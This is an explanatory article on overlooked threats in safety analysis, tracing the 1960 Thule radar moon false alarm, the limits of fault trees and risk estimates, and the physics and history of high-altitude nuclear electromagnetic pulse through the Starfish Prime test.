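# Overlooked weapons effects and unconsidered failure modes in safety-critical systems

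## What does it mean for a list of threats to be incomplete?

An unconsidered failure mode is a way for a system to fail or do harm that the people who analysed its safety left out, rather than one they examined and judged unlikely. Engineers and military planners list the attacks, accidents and malfunctions they can think of, estimate how likely and how serious each one is, and decide what to protect against. Anything missing from the list gets no estimate, and any protection against it is accidental. People have found such gaps in nuclear weapons planning and missile warning, and more recently in self-driving cars and AI models.

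On 5 October 1960 a US radar station at Thule, in Greenland, signalled a Soviet missile attack. It had picked up the rising moon.

### The moon alarm at Thule

Thule was the first site of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), a chain of radars that the US Air Force built to give at least fifteen minutes' notice of missiles coming over the Arctic. The Air Force set out its requirements in November 1957, a month after Sputnik. Ray summarises them in *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an official Air Defense Command study. The goal was 100 per cent reliability, and the network had to work in all weathers. Ray says it also had to reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena, but does not mention the moon in the summary.

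The station began operating around the start of October 1960 with four fixed antennas, each 165 feet high and 400 feet wide. Each antenna sent out two fan-shaped beams, one 3.5 degrees above the horizon and the other at 7 degrees. Budget limits had delayed a separate tracking radar intended partly to reduce false alarms. On 5 October the moon rose through the lower beam and, twenty minutes later, through the upper one. The display at the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado went to alarm level five, the highest at the time.

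A radar of this type measures distance by timing an echo. An echo from a missile at the edge of the system's 4,800-kilometre range would arrive in about 0.03 seconds, while the echo from the moon, about 384,400 kilometres away, took about 2.6 seconds. By then the radar had sent many more pulses, and an echo matched to a later pulse appears to come from something much closer. On the screens the moon looked just like a group of nearer missiles, according to Time's *Reaching for the Moon*, a profile of the project's manager, Brainerd Holmes.

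Accounts differ on how dangerous the moment was. Ray reports that the computers predicted no points of impact and that NORAD staff therefore treated the alarm as false. Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues agree in *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a declassified history from the Institute for Defense Analyses. The computer scientist Alan Borning (*Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, 1987) adds that the system gave the attack a certainty of 99.9 percent, a figure missing from both official histories' accounts of the alarm. Wright (*The Moon and Nuclear War*, 2015) repeats the figure and notes that some versions describe officers calmly checking the equipment, while others describe a "sense of panic".

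Stone and Banner (2000), engineers from Lincoln Laboratory, which helped design the system, give a third version in *Radars for the Detection and Tracking of Ballistic Missiles, Satellites, and Planets*. In it, an Air Force captain at Thule switched off the transmitter in the sector producing the alarms, saw the echoes stop, and worked out that they came from the moon. They date the alarm to 6 September, which is hard to reconcile with the station's opening some three weeks later. The official histories are the safer guide to the date and the reaction, but nobody disputes that the echoes came from the moon.

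The repair was simple once engineers knew the problem. The main contractor proposed a test that would have removed most but not all moon echoes. A member of the Lincoln team then suggested changing the radar's frequency about every two seconds. A signal takes longer than that to reach the moon and return, so a lunar echo would always arrive on a frequency the receiver was no longer tuned to.

### The planner's vocabulary

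A *threat model* states the attacks or harmful effects that a system must withstand, together with the assumptions behind it. At Thule the threat was a salvo of intercontinental missiles, and planners assumed they would take the shortest route, over the Pole, on arcs a computer could extrapolate. A *hazard analysis* is a structured search for ways the system itself could cause harm. For a warning network, the worst of these is a false warning, because somebody might act on it. A *failure mode* is one way a system can fail, such as when the computers count a shower of meteor echoes as missiles.

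Analysts can arrange what they find in a *fault tree*, a diagram that breaks one failure into the events that could cause it. A tree for Thule might have had "false warning reaches NORAD" at the top and branches for meteors, the aurora, faulty electronics and operator error, but a tree drawn from the 1957 requirement would have had no branch for the moon.

*Probabilistic risk assessment* puts numbers on such diagrams. Analysts list the sequences of events that end in an accident, estimate how often each one occurs, and add up the results. For rare sequences that do not overlap, the calculated frequency is

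F = f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ

where each f is the frequency of one listed sequence. The real frequency is F + u, where u stands for all the sequences that nobody listed. Reporting F as the risk amounts to setting u at zero. Analysts can refine every f to three decimal places and learn nothing about u.

Borning gives an example of a correct calculation that can mislead. The physicist Richard Garwin had proposed a system for launching about fifty missiles on warning of an attack, and had calculated the chance that random noise would imitate the coded order to fire. He found that even with a thousand stray signals a minute, accidental firing would shorten the average human life by less than a tenth of a second. Borning accepts the arithmetic but objects that it covers only one path to disaster. Garwin's plan would also have relied on one kind of sensor where the existing rules called for two, and Soviet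 officers who saw fifty missiles coming, armed or not, might have fired back.

### Four ways for a plan to be wrong

An accident can surprise everyone even if it was on the list, because analysts sometimes consider a hazard and wrongly judge it unlikely. Nuclear plants have several safety systems so that one can fail without disaster. If two systems each fail independently once in a thousand demands, both will fail together once in a million. But in 1975 a fire in one cable tray at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama disabled many of these redundant systems at once. Borning's lesson is to distrust very low probabilities that depend on independence. The chance that both systems fail can never be smaller than the chance of a single event that disables both.

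A plan can also include a hazard and get its size badly wrong. Before the first nuclear test, in July 1945, scientists' predictions of the explosive yield ranged from zero to 45 kilotons (Frankel, Scouras and Ullrich, 2015, *The Physical Consequences of Nuclear Weapons Use*). The best estimate is now 21 kilotons. Despite the wide range of their predictions, the scientists all knew that yield was what they were trying to predict.

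Planners leave out other hazards even though specialists know about them. Fire was a known effect of nuclear weapons, but US planners omitted it from their calculations of expected damage because it was hard to quantify. Blast, which was easier to calculate, received the attention and funding.

The remaining kind of omission is a hazard that nobody has thought of. Frankel and colleagues describe several nuclear effects that had not occurred to scientists at the Department of Defense. People discovered some of these effects only when they observed similar natural events.

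The moon alarm is a less clear case of this last kind than it looks, because plenty of people already knew that radio signals bounce off the moon. Borning writes of the people who specified the system that "Nobody had thought about the moon." In his memoir *BMEWS - 510 Full Days*, the former Thule technician Gene McManus (1996) likewise says that the designers had apparently not considered that the beams would reach the moon and come back. But a US Navy engineer, James Trexler, had seen by 1948 that Russian transmissions might reach American receivers that way, according to Project Diana's *the cold war*, a web history of early lunar radio work. Stone and Banner provide evidence from a radar closely related to BMEWS. In June 1959 Lincoln Laboratory's radar at Millstone Hill, Massachusetts, sent a recorded greeting from President Eisenhower to the Canadian prime minister by way of the moon.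 That radar was the development model for the tracking radars of BMEWS, and Thule's surveillance radars had transmitters and receivers patterned on it.

Sixteen months before the alarm, people inside the same programme had used the moon as a reflector. They seem to have missed what this meant for a computer that sorted echoes into missiles and everything else. Whether that counts as a hazard nobody had thought of, or as knowledge that never reached the specification, depends on how one describes the missing item and on whose knowledge counts. The answer affects the remedy, because asking more people might have helped if somebody had already made the connection, but could have turned up nothing if nobody had.

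A hazard can also go from being unforeseen to being known but ignored. The wide reach of the electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion surprised the Defense Department in 1962. The pulse was then known but, like fire, was still left out of damage calculations.

### Surprise and uncertainty

Frankel and colleagues warn against confusing surprises with uncertainties. They define surprises as "unanticipated phenomena uncovered through testing or late-breaking insight". Uncertainty concerns the size or behaviour of something already known, such as an error in a probability or a yield. A surprise often becomes a large uncertainty because researchers discover the effect late, have little time to study it, or find it hard to model. An effect that specialists know about but planners ignore is neither a surprise nor an uncertainty in this sense, and the fault lies in how the organisation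 uses what its members know.

More research can correct the estimate for a known threat, but it gives no estimate for a threat that is not under study. Lincoln Laboratory used the Millstone radar to measure how echoes from meteors and the aurora affected the false-alarm rate. Such work can show that either hazard is ten times as frequent or ten times as large as people thought, but it doesn't provide estimates for sources of echoes that no one is studying.

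Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence. It multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the data under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. New data can shift probability between listed hypotheses, such as meteors and the aurora, but it cannot raise the probability of a hypothesis that starts at zero, and the calculation leaves out any hypothesis that nobody has written down.

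People can still notice when none of their hypotheses fits. McManus recalls that the angles, speeds and frequency shifts of the moon echoes did not match those of a real attack. Data collected for one purpose sometimes reveal something else, so more research on listed hazards may turn up an unlisted one, but there is no assurance that it will. A few days of ordinary operation exposed the moon problem because the radar was observing the real sky rather than conditions its designers had selected.

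Ordinary operation is also limited as a way to find missing threats. Borning points out that a fault like the moon alarm shows up quickly in routine use, but nobody can test a nuclear command system by living through repeated crises. Wright adds that some surprises may be too rare to have happened yet. An event that occurs at random once every thirty years on average has about a 72 percent chance of not occurring in any given ten years, so a decade without one is weak evidence that no such event exists.

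### Why no list can vouch for itself

According to Borning, a typical military software contract calls for a test of every item in the specification. If the system passes every test, its builders know that it handles every item they wrote down. They can also check that the items do not contradict one another and that each one has a prescribed response. But these checks compare the list only with itself or with the machine, so they cannot show whether it includes everything that could happen in the world. Borning extends the point to mathematical proofs that a program meets its specification, since such proofs do not cover anything the specification left out.

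Planners could make the list logically complete by adding a last entry reading "anything else", but nobody can draw the branches beneath such an entry or say how often the events it covers will happen.

Repairing each fault as it appears does not make the list complete either. After the moon, vehicles driving near the Thule antennas and signal generators used for maintenance caused false alarms. Satellites and their fragments then caused more, at Thule and at the second site in Alaska. Ray records a successful fix for each. In November 1979 data simulating an attack got into NORAD's live warning displays. In June 1980 a computer chip failed in a machine that constantly sent filler messages to test the communication lines. Those messages had the same form as attack warnings, with a zero in the field for the number of missiles, and the broken chip filled that field with random digits. According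 to documents published in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), Defense Secretary Harold Brown then told President Carter that "another, unrelated malfunction may someday generate another false alert", but he trusted the people who read the displays.

No planner can supply a complete list of threats, so planners need to know how much of the danger lies outside the list they have. The most direct evidence is the record of what earlier lists left out. That record is biased because it includes only the gaps that somebody eventually found. It also cannot be used to identify the next omission, because each gap in it is now on somebody's list. It may still show which kinds of knowledge go missing, how long they stay missing, and whether the people who wrote the lists had any warning.

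## How does a nuclear explosion above the atmosphere produce a damaging electrical pulse?

Every nuclear explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse (EMP), a brief and strong electromagnetic field. Physicists expected a pulse from the first test in 1945, but they had not considered a second mechanism, which dominates when a weapon explodes above most of the atmosphere. The resulting high-altitude EMP can damage electronics more than a thousand kilometres away, where people would feel no blast or heat.

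### From gamma rays to fast electrons

In *Justification and Verification of High-Altitude EMP Theory*, Longmire (1986) explained the mechanism to engineers who doubted it, more than twenty years after he had worked it out at Los Alamos. His example is a one-megaton weapon exploding at an altitude of 100 kilometres. It releases about 4.2×10¹⁵ joules, about 0.3 per cent of it as gamma rays, which are electromagnetic radiation with a far higher frequency than light. A typical gamma ray carries 3.2×10⁻¹³ joules (two million electronvolts, or 2 MeV), so the weapon emits about 4×10²⁵ of them.

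The gamma rays fly outward at the speed of light in a shell only a few metres thick. Those heading down meet almost nothing until they reach thicker air, where they knock electrons out of air molecules, a process called Compton scattering. On average, these gamma rays pass through 22 grams of air per square centimetre before their first collision. They have passed through that much air by the time they descend to about 30 kilometres. Most first collisions happen around that altitude, in a layer about 6.7 kilometres thick called the pulse's source layer.

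The layer is 70 kilometres below the weapon, so the gamma rays have spread over a sphere of that radius:

N = 4×10²⁵ / 4π(70,000 m)² ≈ 6.5×10¹⁴ per square metre

Each of these gamma rays frees one fast electron, which takes about half the energy and moves in nearly the same direction at 94 per cent of the speed of light. The electrons bunch up behind the gamma rays because they travel almost as fast. If the gamma rays free one electron and then another a metre further on, the first has covered 94 centimetres by the time the second starts, so the two are only six centimetres apart. Longmire averages over the electrons' actual spread of directions and finds that bunching increases their density about elevenfold, which gives roughly 10¹² fast electrons per cubic metre. If they all moved together at nearly the speed of light, they would carry a current of 48 amperes per square metre.

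### A sideways current that keeps pace with the wave

An electron moving straight away from the explosion radiates almost nothing in the direction it is travelling, but the Earth's magnetic field bends its path. In a field of 0.56 gauss, typical of the central United States, an electron of this energy follows a curve with a radius of 85 metres. Collisions with air stop it after about 170 metres, when it has turned about 115 degrees. As it turns, part of its motion is sideways, which creates a current that radiates towards the ground much as the current in an antenna does.

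The contributions add up because the gamma rays and the radio wave both travel at the speed of light, so the wave from the top of the layer reaches each lower slice of air just as the gamma rays are starting a new current there. For a simple case, Longmire added up the radiation of individual electrons, which some critics insisted was the only reliable method, and got the same answer as with a smooth current. The smooth current is a good approximation because the number of electrons in a cubic metre fluctuates by only about one part in a million.

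He derives the growth of the wave from the conservation of energy. A wave with electric field E carries a power of E²/Z₀ through each square metre, where Z₀ is a constant of about 377 ohms. Any power that the current puts into the wave must make E grow, which leads to

dE/dz = −½ Z₀ (J + σE)

Here z is the distance travelled, J is the sideways current density of the fast electrons, and σ is the electrical conductivity of the air. The equation holds separately for each instant after the first gamma rays arrive.

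If the air did not conduct, σ would be zero and the field would simply be the sum of the sideways currents through the layer. Leaving out the minus sign, which only fixes the direction, the result is

E = ½ Z₀ e c N × β sin ωt / (1 − β cos ωt)

where e is the charge of an electron, c the speed of light, β the electron's speed as a fraction of c, and ωt the angle through which it has turned. The top of the fraction comes from the sideways motion and the bottom from the bunching. The field is greatest when cos ωt equals β, after a turn of only 20 degrees:

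E(max) = ½ Z₀ e c N × β / √(1 − β²)

With Longmire's numbers, the first part is about 5.9 million volts per metre and the factor containing β is about 2.8. Their product is 16 million volts per metre.

The same formula explains why the pulse is so short. An electron takes about 105 nanoseconds to turn through 20 degrees, and it travels 30 metres in that time. But it almost keeps up with the wave it produces, so the peak reaches the ground only about 8 nanoseconds after the front of the pulse.

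### How the air limits the pulse

The real field stays far below 16 million volts per metre because the fast electrons also make the air conductive. Each one knocks about 30,000 slower electrons out of air molecules before it stops. The electric field pushes these slower electrons, creating a current that opposes the one feeding the wave. The field stops growing when the two currents cancel, which happens in the equation above when its strength equals J/σ. Physicists call this the saturated field.

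More gamma rays raise this limit only slightly, since they increase J and σ together. A larger weapon produces a slightly stronger field because saturation comes earlier, when fewer slow electrons have accumulated and J/σ is still high. Hartnett (2024), in *The Karzas-Latter-Seiler Model of a High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse*, calculated the peak field for yields from one kiloton to 100 megatons and found that it hardly rises beyond a few hundred kilotons.

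The usual figure for the peak field is 50,000 volts per metre. Longmire, Hamilton and Hahn (1987), in *A Nominal Set of High-Altitude EMP Environments*, obtained it for a 3.3-megaton weapon at 200 kilometres, at a point on the ground 365 kilometres south of the explosion. This is less than one three-hundredth of the field in the non-conducting example. Most of the difference comes from the air's conductivity, although the source layer is also further from the weapon in this case and receives roughly a seventh as many gamma rays per square metre. Longmire and his colleagues used unclassified weapon characteristics, and they warn that their results are not upper bounds.

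Not everyone accepted the figure. *Radiative Reactions and Coherence Modeling in the High Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse* raises the possibility that the pulse slows the electrons that produce it, and that the models had neglected this. A much lower peak would have saved a good deal of public money spent on hardening, which means protecting equipment with shielding, filters or robust components. The objection applies to the simplest version of the theory, which leaves out most of the pulse's effect on the electrons. It is weaker against the 1987 calculation, because the computer code used by Longmire and colleagues tracks the electrons under the combined force of the Earth's magnetic field and the pulse.

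Measurements support the general size of the pulse. *Anthropogenic Space Weather* (Gombosi, Baker and colleagues, 2016) reports that high-altitude tests in 1962 showed fields of tens of thousands of volts per metre that peaked at around 10 nanoseconds. Longmire reports that the theory agreed with data from two of those tests well enough to count as important verification, but the detailed comparison is in a classified companion report, so outsiders cannot check it.

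### Why low-altitude experience misleads

Near the ground, the same gamma rays and Compton scattering produce a different pulse. *The Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (Glasstone and Dolan, 1977), the US government's standard reference, explains this pulse in terms of symmetry. Fast electrons move outward and leave the heavier positive ions behind, which creates a strong radial electric field. If the air were perfectly uniform, the outward currents would balance in every direction and no energy would leave the region as radio waves.

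In practice something always upsets the balance. In a surface burst, the ground absorbs the gamma rays that go down, while those going up and outward still drive electrons through the air, so there is a net vertical current. Higher up, the only large asymmetry is that the air below the explosion is slightly denser than the air above. The radiated field is strongest at right angles to the vertical current and falls off with distance R as

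E = E₀ (R₀/R) sin θ

where R₀ is the radius of the ionised region, E₀ is the field at its edge, and θ is the angle from the vertical. For bursts in the lower atmosphere, Glasstone and Dolan put E₀ at tens to hundreds of volts per metre and R₀ at about 5 to 15 kilometres. Taking 300 volts per metre and the largest radius, the field 100 kilometres away would be about 43 volts per metre. The high-altitude pulse can be a thousand times stronger.

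The Earth's magnetic field is just as strong at low altitude, but the denser air stops electrons before the field can turn them far. At sea level an electron travels only a few metres before it stops, and its turning radius is 85 metres, so its path bends by only a few degrees. This turning does add a short high-frequency signal to the pulse of an ordinary air burst, but a theory without it could still account for most of what instruments near the ground recorded.

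Extending that theory to higher altitudes would have predicted a weak pulse. Early tests also suggested this, because signals at first grew weaker as the explosions moved higher, according to *Nominal High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) Waveforms*, Mobility Engineering Tech's summary of a 2019 report for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency. Then a new and faster signal appeared. Glasstone and Dolan estimate that about one part in ten million of the gamma-ray energy goes into the pulse in a surface burst, and about one part in a hundred in a high-altitude burst.

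Extrapolation would also have predicted the wrong kind of signal. A vertical current produces a wave with a largely vertical electric field, so engineers would set up antennas to match. Over the United States, the Earth's magnetic field dips about 70 degrees from the horizontal and pushes the electrons mostly horizontally. In the 200-kilometre case of Longmire and colleagues, the electric field was almost entirely horizontal. The pulse also rises and falls faster than that of a surface burst, so more of its energy is at high frequencies. An instrument built for the older signal could therefore point the wrong way, respond too slowly and have its measurement range set far too low.

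The affected area differs even more. The dangerous pulse from a one-megaton surface burst reaches perhaps 13 kilometres, and much of that area suffers severe blast damage anyway. A high-altitude pulse reaches every point from which the explosion is above the horizon, which extends to 2,200 kilometres for a burst at an altitude of 400 kilometres. Its strength varies with direction. Electrons that move exactly along a magnetic field line do not turn, so in the northern hemisphere the field is weak just north of the point below the explosion and strong in a curved band to the south. On Hartnett's map of a burst over Topeka, Kansas, this band is shaped like a smile. For a burst over Sydney, the pattern is flipped north to south.

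### A pulse in three parts

Engineers divide the high-altitude pulse into three components by time. The fast pulse described so far is E1, which ends within about a microsecond.

E2 follows E1 and lasts up to about a second. Scattered gamma rays reach the source layer late and produce more current, and neutrons from the weapon add to it by striking the air. Gombosi and colleagues estimate that E2's peak is several hundred times lower than E1's. E2 resembles the pulse from lightning, which most power and telephone systems can already withstand. The researchers consider it dangerous mainly because E1 may have destroyed the protective devices a fraction of a second earlier.

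E3 lasts for minutes and arises when hot, electrically conducting gas disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, rather than from Compton electrons. About a quarter of the weapon's energy goes into its debris, which expands at more than 1,000 kilometres per second and pushes the magnetic field aside. This first part, the "blast wave" or E3A, lasts roughly ten seconds. Most of the remaining energy leaves as X-rays. Those travelling downward heat and ionise the air between 80 and 110 kilometres up, forming a layer that partly screens the ground from the blast wave. Over the next few minutes, the heated upper air rises and carries its charged particles across the magnetic field lines. As in a dynamo, this motion generates electric currents overhead, which induce opposite currents in the ground. Engineers call this second part the "heave", or E3B.

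The most detailed public modelling of E3 is of Starfish Prime, a US test on 9 July 1962 in which a 1.4-megaton weapon exploded 400 kilometres above the Pacific. Its pulse put out street lights in Hawaii. *Sixty Years After, Physicists Model Electromagnetic Pulse of a Once-Secret Nuclear Test* (Boatman, 2022) reports that physicists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory presented a three-dimensional simulation of the test in October 2022. The simulation calculates the behaviour of the ions, electrons and upper-atmosphere gases from basic physical laws. Each run covered nearly two minutes of the pulse in steps of under a millisecond and took two or three days on 10,000 processor cores.

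The simulation reproduced magnetic readings from rockets in 1962. Palmer Dyal, who led those measurements, kept the tapes in his garage for four decades before publishing the data in 2006. The agreement is good evidence for the theory of E3, but it does not test the 50,000-volt figure, which is for E1. Hartnett has since released what he believes is the only publicly available computer code for E1. It uses a simplified 1960s model, and he expects its results to be accurate only to within a factor of ten.

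### What the pulse does to equipment

A metal conductor picks up the pulse as an antenna does, and larger conductors generally collect more. Glasstone and Dolan calculate that E1 from a high burst drives several thousand amperes through a long overhead power line in a fraction of a microsecond. Lightning current rises more slowly, so older lightning arresters may react too late. Current can then arc across the line's insulators. If that happens at many places at once, the whole network may become unstable.

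E3 is far weaker at any one point and has little effect on a small device. But its field lasts many seconds and points the same way over great distances, so the voltage adds up along a line. A field of 10 volts per kilometre would put 2,000 volts across the ends of a 200-kilometre line. The resulting current is nearly steady and can overheat power transformers, which are designed for alternating current.

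E1 can damage transformers as well as electronics, so E3 is not the only threat to transformers. Oak Ridge National Laboratory tested E1-type pulses on twenty distribution transformers, the kind that serve local streets, and reported in 2010 that seven suffered permanent damage to their windings. None of the units with lightning arresters mounted directly on them failed, according to Domestic Preparedness, an emergency-planning publication. This suggests that arresters could cheaply protect distribution transformers, though twenty units is a small sample.

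Electronic components differ widely in how much energy they can absorb without failing. In the tests that Glasstone and Dolan cite, a very short pulse of about 10⁻⁷ joules could ruin a microwave semiconductor diode. An audio transistor failed at about 0.05 joules, and a vacuum tube at about one joule, ten million times as much as the diode. A semiconductor device passes its current through a tiny region of crystal, which a little heat can destroy. A vacuum tube withstands more because its electrodes are solid pieces of metal with empty space between them.

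At 50,000 volts per metre, the wave carries 6.6 million watts through each square metre. Even in 20 nanoseconds, that delivers 0.13 joules per square metre, more than enough to damage the transistor but not the tube. The actual damage depends on how much of this energy the wiring collects and where the wiring carries it. A battery radio with a short antenna would probably survive, while the same transistors at the end of a long cable might not.

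Equipment can also fail without a component burning out. A pulse may flip a switch or change a stored digit, and Glasstone and Dolan estimate that this takes a few hundred to a few thousand times less energy than permanent damage. For that reason, they place fast, low-power digital computers, including those built with vacuum tubes, among the most susceptible systems.

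## What was known about the pulse, by whom and when?

Enrico Fermi expected the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test of July 1945, to cause an electrical disturbance. He calculated that gamma rays would ionise the air for hundreds of yards around the bomb, with an effect like a large bolt of lightning striking nearby. The experimenters shielded every signal line, often twice, but still lost many recordings because the explosion sent stray signals through the wiring and paralysed the instruments. *EMP History*, by the electrical engineer Jerry Emanuelson, quotes these details from the official technical account of the test.

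### Burnt-out equipment and the Minuteman scare

For the next fifteen years, the people who knew the pulse best were experimenters whose equipment it broke. Conrad Longmire, who later explained the high-altitude pulse, described their experience in "Fifty Odd Years of EMP", a memoir in the U.S. Army Nuclear and Chemical Agency's *NBC Report* (2004). He heard about it from John Malik, a Los Alamos physicist who measured gamma rays at the tests. Recorders in shielded bunkers could work, but their mains power supplies burned out, so the experimenters removed the power lines and used batteries. The pulse also punctured the insulation on the miles of coaxial cable running out of the bunkers in many places, so they could never reuse the cable.

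British testers blamed instrument failures in 1952 and 1953 on "radioflash", their name for the pulse. Others studied the signals for their own sake. The Signal Corps Engineering Laboratories' *Measurements and Analysis of Electromagnetic Radiation from Nuclear Detonations* (1956) records a US Army project at the 1953 tests. Malik had many recordings from distant stations, and the period of their oscillations gave a rough estimate of a weapon's yield.

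The possibility of the pulse disabling a weapon in wartime came up in 1960, when the Air Force was developing the Minuteman missile, which had to be able to launch after a nuclear attack. Peter Haas, an Army laboratory scientist, and some British colleagues suggested that a large explosion could push the Earth's magnetic field out of the surrounding air and ground. The sudden change might drive enough current through the cables between launch sites to burn them out.

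The contractor formed a committee of officers, company vice-presidents and engineers, with three theoretical physicists: Longmire from Los Alamos, and Richard Latter and William Karzas from the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the military. Longmire and the RAND physicists both calculated that the ionised air would conduct well enough to hold the magnetic field nearly in place. The cables should survive, but signals leaking through their shields could upset or damage sensitive circuits. Haas had some of the only relevant data, from a 1957 Nevada test where he had tried to measure currents in buried wires. The pulse disrupted most of his measurements, but he recorded peak currents at several distances. Longmire used these to estimate what a larger weapon would do.

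*The Electromagnetic Pulse and Its Effects*, a chapter of Glasstone and Dolan's government handbook, also says that people recognized around 1960 that military and civilian systems might be vulnerable. So the pulse was treated as a nuisance on the test range for about fifteen years before it was considered a threat. At that point, people considered only the pulse they had already encountered, from explosions near the ground.

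### Bethe's estimate and the odd signal from Yucca

The theory of the high-altitude pulse was wrong at the time. According to Emanuelson, a 1957 paper by Hans Bethe extrapolated from low-altitude explosions and predicted a field more than a thousand times too weak. Experimenters who relied on his figure then had trouble recording the real pulse. An error of that size is plausible, because extrapolating from low altitude does give roughly that result, but the paper is still classified and Emanuelson cites no other document for the number.

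Bethe himself was cautious about such predictions. His partly declassified paper in *Detection of High Altitude Tests* predates two US high-altitude rocket tests in August 1958. In it, he warned that there was no experimental evidence from 100,000 feet or above, and that some of his figures were "estimates rather than proper calculations". An electromagnetic signal is first on his list of effects on the ground, though censors have blacked out the description. Bethe wanted to catch secret tests, and he thought that this signal, together with a radio blackout, would identify a high-altitude explosion almost uniquely.

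Longmire's memoir mentions neither Bethe's theory nor the test that first contradicted it. He writes that the pulse measured in 1962 was much larger than people had thought likely, "although no specific predictive calculations had been made". The lack of calculations is hard to reconcile with a detailed theory in 1957. Perhaps Bethe made a general estimate and nobody calculated the fields for the 1962 explosions. Longmire also says he was unfamiliar with the subject before 1960, so he may not have known of Bethe's paper. Both accounts support the view that scientists expected too weak a pulse, but only Emanuelson's supports the thousandfold figure and Bethe's part in the error.

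The first contrary evidence came from a test called Yucca on 28 April 1958. The crew of the aircraft carrier USS Boxer released a helium balloon carrying a 1.7-kiloton weapon, which exploded over the Pacific at 26 kilometres. Experimenters had set up oscilloscopes and cameras on two islands, Wotho and Kusaie. On Wotho several camera shutters failed to open, and the signal would in any case have been about five times too strong for the oscilloscopes. The equipment on Kusaie worked and recorded a waveform "radically different from that expected", according to the preliminary report, which Emanuelson quotes. The first peak was positive, whereas earlier ones had been negative. Most of the signal was at around 4 megahertz, well above the usual frequencies, and the electric field was horizontal, although the experimenters had expected it to be vertical.

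The report suggested that the difference arose because the great height of the explosion might have given high frequencies an easier path to the island. This explanation left the accepted theory of the signal's source unchanged. Emanuelson says that scientists then generally ignored the recording until 1962.

With hindsight, the high frequencies and the horizontal field are what one would expect from electrons turning in the Earth's magnetic field. The case was weaker in 1958, because there was only one good recording, from one small weapon, and radio propagation through the upper atmosphere does depend on frequency. Yucca was also a borderline example. Malik's chapter in *United States High-Altitude Test Experiences* (1976), a review of the tests by the Los Alamos physicist Herman Hoerlin, puts the lower limit for this kind of pulse at about 30 kilometres. Hoerlin groups Yucca with explosions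 that looked much like those at sea level, so a scientist who studied the fireball would have had little reason to suspect a new effect.

The next tests, Teak and Orange, offered a better opportunity to measure the pulse but produced less data. In August 1958, two rockets carried 3.8-megaton weapons to 77 and 43 kilometres. Emanuelson reports that the experimenters apparently obtained no data on the pulse apart from disturbances of the Earth's magnetic field. A moratorium then stopped American high-altitude testing until 1962.

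The theory was still incomplete when Karzas and Latter (1961), in *Electromagnetic Radiation from a Nuclear Explosion in Space*, described electrons that gamma rays knock out of the weapon's surface. The positive charge left behind pulls the electrons back, and they radiate as they accelerate. Like Bethe, Karzas and Latter wanted to know whether they could use the signal to detect a distant explosion.

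Soviet scientists had no obvious lead. Aleksandr Kompaneets openly published a theory of the pulse in 1958. Robert Pfeffer, an Army specialist writing in the same issue of *NBC Report* as Longmire, praises the early journal articles for describing the high-altitude pulse correctly. But Emanuelson points out that Victor Gilinsky of RAND found significant errors in Kompaneets's analysis in 1964, and that many people without access to secret data had meanwhile assumed it was accurate.

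### Starfish Prime and the streetlights of Honolulu

The United States resumed high-altitude tests in 1962, mainly to study radio and radar blackout, which an attacker might use to hide incoming missiles. Starfish Prime exploded above the Pacific near Johnston Island at 11 p.m. on 8 July, Honolulu time (9 July UTC). Its pulse went off the scale of the recording equipment available to Malik, so he could not determine its peak or true shape.

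The unplanned evidence came from Hawaii, about 1,445 kilometres away. Malik's chapter in Hoerlin's review lists failures in streetlights on Oahu, in the input stages of instruments that probed the upper atmosphere, and in the rectifiers of some radio receivers. A microwave relay station on Kauai probably failed too. But the rest of the telephone system had no trouble, repair shops saw no apparent rise in broken radios or televisions, and the telemetry on the many instrument rockets kept working.

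Later accounts reported more damage. In October 1967 the newspaper *Electronic News* reported that hundreds of burglar alarms had gone off in Honolulu and that circuit breakers "started blowing like popcorn". Pfeffer says that people cited this article for years as the reason to protect equipment. In a sceptical 1987 paper, *Effect of the Fast Nuclear Electromagnetic Pulse on the Electric Power Grid*, Mario Rabinowitz found no support for the claim about circuit breakers. The Hawaiian Electric Company had reported that none opened and that there was no breakdown of its power lines. In the 981-page record of a Senate hearing held a year after the test, Rabinowitz found mentions of burglar alarms but not of any electrical disturbance on the utility's system. A colonel from the agency that ran the test had told the senators that burglar alarms "also are very sensitive".

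The streetlights are the best-documented case. Charles Vittitoe (1989), in *Did High-Altitude EMP Cause the Hawaiian Streetlight Incident?*, a study for Sandia National Laboratories, reconstructed one of the circuits that failed. Its lamps were wired in series on a loop fed by a transformer. A crude fuse, made of two lead disks separated by a thin plastic washer, was connected across the transformer's output. If the loop broke, the voltage rose until, at roughly a thousand volts, it burned through the plastic, and current then flowed through the fuse instead of the lamps. On the night of the test, the plastic burned through in loops that were intact, and their lamps went dark. No lamp filaments had failed, and repair crews filed the disks clean and put them back.

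About thirty loops went out, roughly 1 per cent of the island's streetlights. A severe storm typically took out about four. Newspapers quoted residents who saw the lights go out at the instant of the flash. Vittitoe calculated the voltage that the pulse would have produced on a loop in Ferdinand Street, about 900 metres long with its wires 37 centimetres apart. The street's direction let the voltage build up as the wave travelled along it, and the pulse rose so fast that much of the voltage appeared before the reflection from the ground could cancel it. The calculated voltage was just about enough to burn through a fuse. That would explain why some loops failed while most did not, and Vittitoe concluded that the pulse was the cause.

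Rabinowitz argues from the same closeness to the threshold that the pulse was weak, since it could barely trip an antiquated system that often failed anyway. He also prefers the Senate testimony that the explosion was only 500 miles from Honolulu, which would make the slight damage even more reassuring. The coordinates Vittitoe gives rule out that distance, since they put the explosion nearly 900 miles from the city.

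The two men largely agree about what happened in Honolulu. It is harder to say what the same weapon would have done elsewhere. Emanuelson gives the peak field in Hawaii as about 5,600 volts per metre, and cites later calculations of 22,000 to 30,000 volts per metre for an identical explosion over the northern United States, where the Earth's magnetic field is stronger and points in a different direction. He says the modest damage in Hawaii led some scientists to underestimate the problem in the early years.

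### The tests over Kazakhstan

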